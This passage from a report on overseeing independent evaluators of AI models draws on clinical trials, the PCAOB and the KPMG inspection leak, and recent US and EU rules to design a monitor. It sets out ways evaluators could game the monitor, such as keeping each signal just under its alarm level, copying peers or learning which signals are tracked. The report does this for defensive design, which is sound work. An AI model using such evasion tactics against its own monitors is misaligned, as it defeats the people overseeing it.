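The results in the first row look excellent, but it is unclear how the researchers established which sites really had unusual data. The last row comes from the only controlled study designed in advance. Visitors found serious problems at 37 of the 42 flagged sites (88%), but also at 34 of the 42 comparison sites (81%). When the researchers left out problems with patients' consent, which are hard to judge without a visit, the gap widened to 69% against 45%. Cragg and colleagues concluded that no method for choosing which sites to visit had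 yet proved reliable enough for wider use.

Regulators nevertheless support central monitoring. The current international guideline, ICH E6(R3) of January 2025, allows sponsors to use central monitoring with or without site visits, and notes that such monitoring can help identify sites with unreliable data. It also says sponsors should set acceptable ranges in advance where relevant, and look for a systemic problem when results fall outside them. That seems a sensible use of a fallible tool, since a result outside the range leads to an inquiry and not directly to a penalty.

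A monitor of AI evaluators would find comparison harder than these sponsors do, because 40 evaluators running different tests are less alike than 60 hospitals following the same instructions. De Viron and colleagues also warn that the method may miss a problem that affects more than about 20% of the data, so it could miss leniency common to many evaluators. But a monitor with saved transcripts can have someone grade them again, whereas a sponsor often can't establish what happened to a patient.

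### From an alarm to a correction

The response to an alarm should become more serious only as the evidence improves.

| Step | When it applies | Action | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recheck of the records | Any alarm | Look for missing data, a new grader version or a change in the mix of tasks | Monitor's analyst |
| Blind regrading | No innocent explanation in the records | Have outside graders regrade a random sample from several developers, with names removed | Head of the monitoring body |
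| Reassignment | Regrading confirms a lean above a preset size | Give that developer's work to another evaluator | Panel without ties to the evaluator or the developers |
| Correction | The lean could have changed a published result | Regrade the work and publish the old and new results together | The same panel |

Blind regrading has to use new judgements, because the scores that set off an alarm exaggerate the bias. If an evaluator's true bias is one standard error of the monthly estimate, the months that cross the 1% alarm level will show an average bias of about 2.8 standard errors. The evaluator will then seem to improve the next month, even if no one has intervened.

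The stroke trial followed roughly this sequence. A statistical assessment in June 1992 led to an audit in January 1993 and then to an analysis of blood samples, which confirmed the fraud in June 1993. The trial's leaders then excluded the centre. Confirming the fraud took a year, which is a long time if a company is waiting to release a model. For high-stakes tests, the monitor could add a second grader as soon as the records fail to explain an alarm, without waiting to establish who is right.

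Reassignment doesn't require proof of a motive, since the scores are wrong either way. The evaluator should still see the regraded transcripts and have a chance to reply before the panel decides, because a specialist may have noticed something the outside graders missed.

Excluding the fraudulent centre barely changed the stroke trial's results. De Viron and colleagues explain that fraud affecting every treatment group equally can hide a drug's benefit but can't create one. Bias toward one AI developer, however, can make a model look safer than it is. Suppose a dangerous-capability test has a threshold of 50%, an evaluator published a score of 47%, and regrading a sample suggests that the score was 5 points too low. The corrected estimate is 52%, so someone should regrade every answer and reconsider the safeguards, even if the model is already on sale.

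### How evaluators may adapt to the monitor

Evaluators who know that the monitor compares them with one another have a reason to give the score they expect the others to give. Suppose five evaluators make independent errors with a standard deviation of 3 points. Their average then has a typical error of 1.3 points. If they start guessing one another's scores and the correlation between their errors rises to 0.6, the typical error of the average grows to 2.5 points. Their scores also move closer together, and the standard deviation around their own average falls from 3 points to 1.9. A monitor that treats disagreement as a fault would therefore record an improvement even though the average had become less accurate.

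Planted cases help here because they reward graders for being right instead of for agreeing with each other. They can also reveal copying. If two graders each get 10% of planted cases wrong and their errors are independent, they should disagree on about 18% of cases. If they disagree on only 5% of their ordinary work, they may be copying. But they may just be making the same honest mistakes on hard cases, so the monitor should compare how often they disagree on ordinary work and on planted cases of similar difficulty.

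An evaluator may also become harsh in order to look independent. Suppose 70% of runs deserve a pass, and an evaluator misjudges 10% of the good runs and 10% of the bad ones. It then becomes stricter, passing only 5% of the bad runs but failing 25% of the good ones. If the monitor measures only false passes, the measured error rate halves, even though total errors have risen from 10% to 19% of all runs. Evaluators will also learn that only false passes are penalised. The monitor should therefore plant good work as well as bad, and treat unfair harshness toward a developer as seriously as favouritism.

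Evaluators may also learn which signals the monitor tracks and move the bias elsewhere. An evaluator who knows about the test for clustering at a threshold can push a score several points past the threshold instead of just over it. One who knows that the monitor tracks reversals can decide doubtful cases in the developer's favor before recording the first grade. If the monitor covers only grading, the evaluator can choose easier questions.

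A careful evaluator could also keep every signal just below its alarm level. If all five are two standard errors in the developer's favour, none crosses the 1% level, which requires 2.33. But if the signals are independent, together they amount to about 4.5 standard errors, which a fair evaluator would reach about once in 250,000 checks. A combined score like de Viron and colleagues' therefore makes this strategy much harder, but the monitor has to count that score as an additional signal in the alarm budget.

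### Published rules and secret checks

Publishing the monitor's rules is fair to evaluators and may deter bias, as the announced checks in Gujarat and Houston may have done. De Viron and colleagues expect investigators to commit less fraud if they know someone is looking for it, though they offer this as an opinion. Published rules also let outsiders check that the monitor applies the same standard to everyone.

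The case for secrecy is that evaluators can avoid a check if they know its details, just as developers can train for a fixed, public set of tasks. Truong and colleagues' remedy is to draw tasks at random from a private pool, which should also work for a monitor. The monitor could publish the kinds of conduct it looks for, the chance of a recheck and the consequences, but keep secret which cases are planted, which anchors it is using, and which optional signals it will calculate in a given month.

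Secrecy also lets the monitor pick whichever check makes a disliked evaluator look bad. To prevent this, the monitor can write down its secret checks in advance and publish a digital fingerprint of the file. When it reveals the file a year later, anyone can confirm that the checks have not changed. It should retire those checks once they are public.

Secret checks should be used only to start an inquiry, because an evaluator can't easily defend itself against a test it isn't allowed to see. Any decision to reassign an evaluator or correct a published score should be based on regraded transcripts that the evaluator can read and dispute.

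## Who checks the monitors

A monitor can fail in much the same ways as an evaluator. It may miss bias, accuse fair evaluators of it, or go easier on some developers than on others. It also needs funding. An outsider can test a monitor on data where the correct answer is known, and an institution can oversee it.

### Testing a monitor with inserted bias

In a technical audit, the auditor copies real logs from the monitor's records and alters some of the copies so that one evaluator appears to favour one developer by a known amount. The monitor then analyses all the copies without knowing which ones the auditor altered. Researchers tested hospital monitoring in the same way by planting simulated fraud in clinical trial data.

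The real logs may already contain bias, so the auditor first has to remove it. One method is to keep all the grades for each run together but shuffle the developers' names among runs that a panel of evaluators graded similarly. If evaluator X was generous to developer A, the shuffling spreads that generosity evenly over all developers. The shuffled copies serve as the unbiased logs, and the auditor inserts bias into some of them.

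Suppose evaluator X passes 55% of developer A's runs. To raise that to 63%, the auditor changes 18% of the failures X gave A into passes. The auditor mostly chooses borderline runs, because a biased evaluator would rarely pass runs that clearly failed. In other copies, the bias might grow by one percentage point a month, or X might discard A's failures as invalid. An alarm counts as a detection only if it comes after the bias begins and identifies the right evaluator and developer.

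The table shows roughly what to expect from a monitor that checks one signal for one evaluator each month at the 1% level, if the months are independent.

| Inserted bias (standard errors per month) | Alarm within 3 months | Alarm within 12 months | Typical month of first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 11% | – |
| 1 | 25% | 69% | 8th |
| 2 | 75% | Over 99% | 2nd |
| 3 | 98% | Nearly 100% | 1st |

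The audit shows whether the monitor performs this well in practice. If the monitor detects a bias of two standard errors within three months in only 40% of the copies, its software may be dropping some of the runs. If it raises alarms on 30% of the unbiased copies in a year, instead of 11%, its tests probably treat related grades as independent. The auditor has to report both rates, because a monitor that raised an alarm on every log would detect every bias. The audit should also cover several years of logs, since all copies of one year's logs share the same peculiarities.

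The same method can show whether the monitor itself favours a developer. The auditor makes two versions of each altered log, identical except that the names of developers A and B are swapped. Suppose that in 100 such pairs, the monitor's staff report the bias in both versions 60 times, only in the version that favours B 20 times, and only in the version that favours A 5 times. If the names made no difference, a split as uneven as 20 to 5 would occur about one time in 250. An automatic calculation would give the same result for both versions, so the likely cause is someone who sees the names and decides which alarms to pursue.

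The auditor can test the monitors realistically by putting altered logs into their ordinary work. The head of the monitoring body would have to know about the test, so that they could stop it before anyone accused a real evaluator.

### What inserted bias cannot test

An auditor can insert only the kinds of bias that someone has thought of, so a monitor might detect every altered grade and still miss an evaluator who favours a developer in some new way. One partial remedy is to give an outside team the monitor's published rules and pay it to hide as large a bias as it can. If the team regularly hides a six-point bias, evaluators probably could too.

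Altered logs also can't test for bias that leaves no trace in a log. An evaluator may drop a line of questioning after a phone call from the developer, or choose easy questions before the first run. Inserted bias tends to be tidier than real bias, so a technical audit probably overstates the detection rate. It may also understate the false-alarm rate, because shuffling the names removes innocent patterns, such as those caused by a specialist's better understanding of one developer's model.

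A second way of finding bias can give a rough idea of how much the monitor misses. Suppose the monitor identifies 12 biased evaluators, blind regrading of everyone's work identifies 10, and 6 are on both lists. The monitor caught 6 of the 10 that regrading found, so it seems to catch about 60% of biased evaluators. If the 12 it identified are about 60% of the total, there are about 20 in all. The two methods together found 16, so about 4 remain undetected. Ecologists use this calculation to estimate animal populations. It assumes that the two methods work independently. If both mainly catch blatant cases, the true number of undetected biased evaluators is higher.

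### How the United States inspects financial auditors

The best-known institution that monitors other monitors is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. It inspects the firms that audit public companies, every year if they have more than 100 such clients and at least every three years otherwise.

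The board's inspectors choose some audits at random and others because they seem risky, and they usually review only the most difficult parts of each. They look for cases where the firm lacked enough evidence to support its opinion. The board publishes these cases without naming the clients. It keeps criticisms of a firm's quality controls secret if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months.

Inspectors found serious deficiencies in 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024. Those figures don't show how common bad audits are, because inspectors deliberately look for audits likely to have problems. They also don't measure bias toward clients, because an auditor could keep excellent records and still settle every doubtful question in the client's favour. Inspectors of AI evaluators would therefore need to compare each evaluator's results across developers as well as inspect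 individual assessments.

There is decent evidence that the inspections improve audits. In 2016, the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux studied foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States, comparing those in countries that allowed the board to inspect them with those in countries that refused. Auditors subject to inspection issued more warnings that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients' earnings also showed fewer signs of manipulation. This isn't conclusive, because countries that admit foreign inspectors may differ from the others in other ways. In a 2020 paper, Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett found that share prices responded more strongly to earnings news after the inspection programme began, which suggests investors had more confidence in the accounts.

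The board's funding protects it from the firms it inspects. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports that public companies and securities dealers have to pay the board a fee, and that it can take legal action against those that don't. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees the board and approves its budget.

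The board is more vulnerable to politicians. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished it and moved its work to the SEC, but the proposal failed in the Senate. In November 2026, Kalkar and colleagues still described the board as an independent nonprofit and recommended it as a model for AI.

### The KPMG inspection lists

Inspectors found serious deficiencies in about half of the audits they reviewed in 2014 at KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms. Over the next few years, senior people at KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits that the board planned to inspect. The first information came from a former board employee whom KPMG had hired. Later lists came from someone who still worked at the board and, according to prosecutors, wanted a job at KPMG. The firm's staff reviewed the listed audits and revised the working papers before the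 inspectors arrived.

A KPMG partner, rather than the inspections, exposed the scheme in early 2017. She learned in advance that inspectors would review one of her audits and reported the leak. KPMG informed the regulators and dismissed those involved. In 2019 it agreed to pay the SEC $50 million, in a settlement that also covered cheating by its staff on internal training exams.

A leaked list of the runs to be rechecked would be just as damaging to a monitor of AI evaluators. Suppose the monitor secretly picks 200 of 1,000 runs at random to recheck, and an evaluator falsifies 50 grades. If the list stays secret, the chance that the recheck misses all 50 is about one in 96,000. If the evaluator has the list, it can choose all 50 from the other 800 runs, and the recheck will miss every one.

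KPMG gained from the leaked lists because its staff could still improve the files. A leak is less useful if the monitor draws its sample after the grades are final and already holds fingerprints of the logs. The monitor can also recheck a few cases that were not on any list. If graders made errors in 2% of the listed cases and 15% of the unlisted ones, someone has probably leaked the list.

These measures don't solve the problem of a monitor's staff hoping to work for an evaluator. A waiting period before they can take such a job would help, though it might also make the monitor's jobs harder to fill.

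### Accreditation and peer review

Testing laboratories usually answer to an accreditor, an organisation that visits them, examines their methods and staff, and confirms that they are competent to do particular tests. The international standard for laboratories is ISO/IEC 17025, and the one for accreditors is ISO/IEC 17011. Accreditors from different countries evaluate one another, normally at least every four years, and accept one another's decisions, so no single body is permanently in charge.

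An accreditor of AI evaluators would have little to test them against. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for bodies that certify a company's system for managing AI, but a company with excellent procedures can still have a dangerous model. Kalkar and colleagues report that no criteria or institutions yet exist for certifying individual AI evaluators. They suggest hidden proficiency tests like those in forensic laboratories, and accreditation for particular kinds of work, so that an organisation qualified to assess AI tutors would not automatically be qualified to assess hacking ability. They also cite ABET, the American nonprofit that accredits engineering degrees using expert peer review, periodic reassessment and formal appeals.

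Peer review works less well when reviewers share an interest in leniency. Before 2002, America's large accounting firms reviewed one another. In January 2002, a month after Enron went bankrupt, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, announced that it had passed a review by its competitor Deloitte. A firm that gave a competitor a bad review could expect one in return, and a scandal would hurt them all. The field of AI evaluation may be more exposed to this problem because it is small and its members often share funders.

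### Laws and standards for AI evaluators

Several American states passed laws on AI evaluators in 2026. The table compares them with a federal bill, the European Union's code and a voluntary standard. Most of these have formal rules on independence, covering matters such as payment and conflicts of interest, but no regular check on whether evaluators' results are biased.

| Arrangement | Whom it covers | Rules on independence | Monitoring of evaluators' results |
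|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Evaluators that want state recognition | Pay can't depend on the result | None routine |
| California AB 1405 | Anyone who audits compliance with state AI law, from 2029 | No ties likely to impair judgement | Only after a complaint |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers, which need a yearly audit from 2028 | No financial interest in each other | None |
| Connecticut pilot | Up to five approved verifiers | Applicants submit a policy on conflicts | Partial |
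| FRONTIER AI Act (proposed) | The largest developers, assessed every six months | Federal licence | No routine rechecks in published summaries |
| EU Code of Practice | Developers that sign its safety chapter | Evaluators must be independent and qualified | None routine, though the EU can test models itself |
| AEF-1 | Evaluators that adopt it | Minimum conditions and disclosure | None |

SB 813 concerns independent verification organisations, private bodies that a government approves to assess AI systems. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until 2028 to write the criteria for approving these bodies and the procedures for suspending them. Grounds for suspension include misrepresentations in audit reports and conduct that casts doubt on a verifier's objectivity. But the verifiers' annual reports to the state cover only their methods, governance and funding,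 so the state would have trouble spotting a pattern of lenient results. An earlier version of the bill would have created a dedicated AI standards commission, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly, but the final law gives the job to an existing agency. The law doesn't require any developer to use a verifier, and the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls it a voluntary framework.

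AB 1405 has stricter rules but covers only audits of whether a company's internal controls comply with state law. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors can't assess their own work or assign anyone who, in the past 12 months, was responsible at the developer for the subject of the audit. They also can't seek a job with the developer during the audit. An earlier version would have barred them from taking such a job for a year afterwards, but the final law doesn't, so an auditor could accept an offer soon after the audit ends.

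AB 1405 lets the public report misconduct to the state and protects auditors' employees who do so. That protection matters because an insider exposed the KPMG scheme. Auditors must also keep the evidence behind their results for ten years. A monitor could use those records for blind regrading, but the law doesn't require anyone to do this unless there is a complaint.

According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), Illinois was the first state to require yearly independent audits of large AI developers. The governor signed the law on July 6. Under the engrossed bill, an earlier version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, each developer chooses and pays its own auditor. The auditor checks whether the company follows its published safety framework and reports any conflicts of interest. The developer then publishes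 the report with redactions. Nobody licenses the auditors or reviews their work, and working papers that reach the state are exempt from public records requests.

The Illinois bill bars the developer and auditor from having "a financial interest in the other party", but doesn't define the phrase. The phrase clearly covers shares, but may not cover a large commercial partnership like the one between Accenture and Anthropic. California's AB 1405 is clearer on this point because it also covers business relationships.

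Connecticut's pilot comes closest to monitoring results. Under the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), it runs from October 2027 to March 2031. Verifiers must share data with the state, which can withdraw a verifier's approval if its process is "ineffective or misleading". The state can also withdraw approval if a verified model causes the kind of harm that the verifier claimed to prevent and the harm reveals a serious flaw in the verifier's methods. The state must evaluate the whole programme with a University of Connecticut institute by the end of 2028.

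The pilot has two weaknesses as a check on bias. Applicants propose their own definitions of acceptable risk, so a lenient verifier can propose a lax one, though the state could refuse to approve it. And serious harm is too rare to reveal leniency quickly. Suppose the verifiers approve 20 models, each with a 1% yearly chance of causing serious harm if verification is strict and 3% if it is lax. Even if every verifier is lax, there is a 54% chance that none of the models will cause serious harm in a year. The state would learn much more by using the shared data to regrade some of the verifiers' work.

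Federal legislators introduced the bipartisan FRONTIER AI Act in July 2026. Kalkar and colleagues summarise it as requiring the largest developers to be assessed every six months by organisations licensed through the Department of Commerce. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* adds that these verifiers would report to federal overseers. The overseers could use the reports to compare verifiers, but neither summary mentions a duty to do so. An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, would have protected verifiers from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct, so people harmed by a developer could not have sued a verifier that was merely careless.

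The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show they comply with the AI Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter commit to having independent outside evaluators test their riskiest models. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they search early and can't find a qualified evaluator. The Code doesn't set up routine checks of evaluators' results. But the AI Act lets the AI Office test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, which could expose an evaluator who had been too generous.

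AEF-1 is a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations. It sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency. SecureBio was following the standard when it disclosed that OpenAI had given it only four days to test Astra, which let readers judge how far to trust the result. But the standard depends on evaluators to report their own departures from it, and nobody rechecks their work.

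### An auditor of auditors, pooled money, or insurers

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. The government would approve the nonprofit's standards, and the nonprofit could punish bad auditors, for example by withdrawing their accreditation. The paper also recommends that AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers fund independent studies of audit quality and publish the results, which could start before any law passes.

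The objection to a single overseer is that all oversight then depends on one body. The KPMG case shows that the people an overseer regulates can corrupt its staff, and the 2025 bill shows that politicians can try to close it. An overseer may also hire heavily from the field it regulates. Several of the paper's many contributors work for organisations that the new body would oversee, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. They know the field well but also have an interest in what the rules require.

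Kalkar and colleagues would divide the work among more institutions. An oversight body would approve verifiers and review some of their assessments, chosen at random, because the stakes are high, or because of credible complaints. It would accept each assessment, ask for corrections, or declare it seriously deficient. A verifier whose conclusions lacked support would have to redo the analysis at its own expense, and repeated failures would stop it from getting new work.

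Random reviews are essential to this plan because only they can show how common deficient assessments are, but there may be too few for a precise estimate. If the body reviews ten random assessments and finds nothing wrong, it can be 95% confident only that no more than 26% of all assessments are deficient. After 30 clean reviews, that limit would fall to about 10%. Reviewing one assessment at a time can also miss a small, consistent lean toward one developer, so the body would need statistical monitoring.

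Companies would pay compulsory fees into a common fund, and a separately governed administrator would choose and pay the verifiers. As in the Gujarat reform, the company under assessment would not choose who examines it. It could object to a verifier only over a documented conflict of interest or lack of qualifications. Part of the fund would pay for repeat assessments, which neither the companies nor the original verifier could block. Verifiers would get paid for completing agreed stages of work, whatever they found.

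Compulsory fees matter because voluntary funding can stop. Kalkar and colleagues give the example of Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals about posts that the company removes. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the board, but the board still depends on Meta to add money to the trust. They also describe the Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution with money from both the car industry and the US government. One of its committees oversees the research, and a separate, independent committee reviews it. A monitor of AI evaluators could copy this two-committee structure, with one group running the monitor and another commissioning technical audits of it.

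The main difficulty with this plan is that it needs an oversight body, a fund administrator, certifiers and validation institutes, most of which don't exist yet, as the paper acknowledges. Developers release new models every couple of months, and a system with so many steps could take longer than that to produce one assessment. The fund administrator would also sit inside the oversight body, so even with separate governance, a captured oversight body might influence who gets work.

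An AI Frontiers essay, republished by the Institute for Law & AI, argues that verification fails if developers choose and pay the verifiers. It proposes compulsory liability insurance instead, so that whoever assesses the risk loses money by underestimating it. Suppose an insurer covers a developer for $500 million. If a lenient assessment puts the yearly chance of a full claim at 0.5% when it is actually 2%, the insurer's expected loss is $10 million a year instead of $2.5 million, so it has good reason to pay to check whether the assessment is accurate. A post from the Institute for Law & AI, written by an employee of an AI insurance company, adds that insurers benefit from reducing risks after they issue a policy. Car insurers, for example, offer safety training and track how customers drive.

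The objection is that insurers may not see the risk. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* argues that insurers don't know which models their customers use or whether the promised safeguards exist. Insurance against cyberattacks took about 20 years to mature, and even then insurers mostly priced the risk without making customers reduce it.

An insurer's interest in accuracy also stops at the policy limit. If a disaster costs $20 billion and the policy covers $500 million, the insurer pays only 2.5% of the loss. Insurers have little reason to care about an inflated score on a mathematics benchmark, which may mislead customers but won't lead to a large claim. Insurance is therefore more useful as an additional check on safety assessments than as a replacement for monitoring.

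The proposals are compatible. A common fund could pay for assessments and an overseer could inspect them, while insurers could commission their own. If the insurers' evaluators kept reaching harsher conclusions than the others, a monitor might suspect the others of favoring developers, though insurers may also prefer pessimistic results that justify higher premiums.

### Where the checking ends

If evaluators need a monitor and the monitor needs an auditor, the auditor presumably needs a checker too, and the series could go on forever. Even an endless series would add little work, because each level has to check only a sample of the level below. Suppose evaluators grade 100,000 runs and each level regrades 5% of the runs graded by the level below. The monitor would regrade 5,000 runs, the auditor 250, and the auditor's checker about 12. All the levels together would add only about 5.3% to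 the original work, but the checker couldn't learn much about the auditor from a dozen runs.

Extra levels also become less useful because checkers tend to share blind spots. Suppose each level misses 30% of serious problems, and a third of those, or 10% of all serious problems, are ones no level can detect. If the levels otherwise work independently, two of them together miss 14%, three miss 11% and four miss 10.2%. Adding more levels of the same kind will never bring the figure below 10%. A different kind of check, such as whistleblowing or data on harm after release, would probably catch more than a fourth level would.

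One way to end the regress of monitors is to appoint a final authority. Kalkar and colleagues would let an arbitrator make binding decisions when a developer refuses to give a verifier information. For financial auditors, the SEC oversees the PCAOB, and the SEC answers to Congress and the courts. Someone has to make the final decision on whether an evaluator loses its licence, since otherwise a well-funded company could dispute the matter indefinitely. But a final decision can be wrong, and a court usually can't tell whether an evaluator's scores were eight points too high.

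The alternative is for several bodies to check one another, as accreditors do. Evaluators could commission the technical audits of the monitor, the monitor could check the evaluators, and outside researchers could check both. Arthur Andersen's clean review shows that this fails when everyone benefits from leniency, so some of the checkers should have opposing interests. Rival developers, for example, have a strong incentive to expose an evaluator who favours a competitor. But they would also make many weak complaints, and they wouldn't object to an evaluator who was lenient with the whole industry, though insurers and groups representing the public might.

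Mutual checks work only if outsiders can get the data. A monitor could publish the results of its technical audits, the number of alarms it raised, and what happened after each alarm. After a delay, it could also release grades with the evaluators and developers under code names, so that anyone could recalculate the signals. But the field has so few companies that readers might easily guess who is who, and some transcripts of dangerous-capability tests should never become public.

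A final authority is still needed for that material. California's laws already require evaluators to keep some evidence for years, including unredacted copies of reports they publish with redactions. If the public data suggested a problem, a court or regulator could open these records and have someone regrade the work. The authority could then rule on new evidence without having to trust the evaluator or the monitor.
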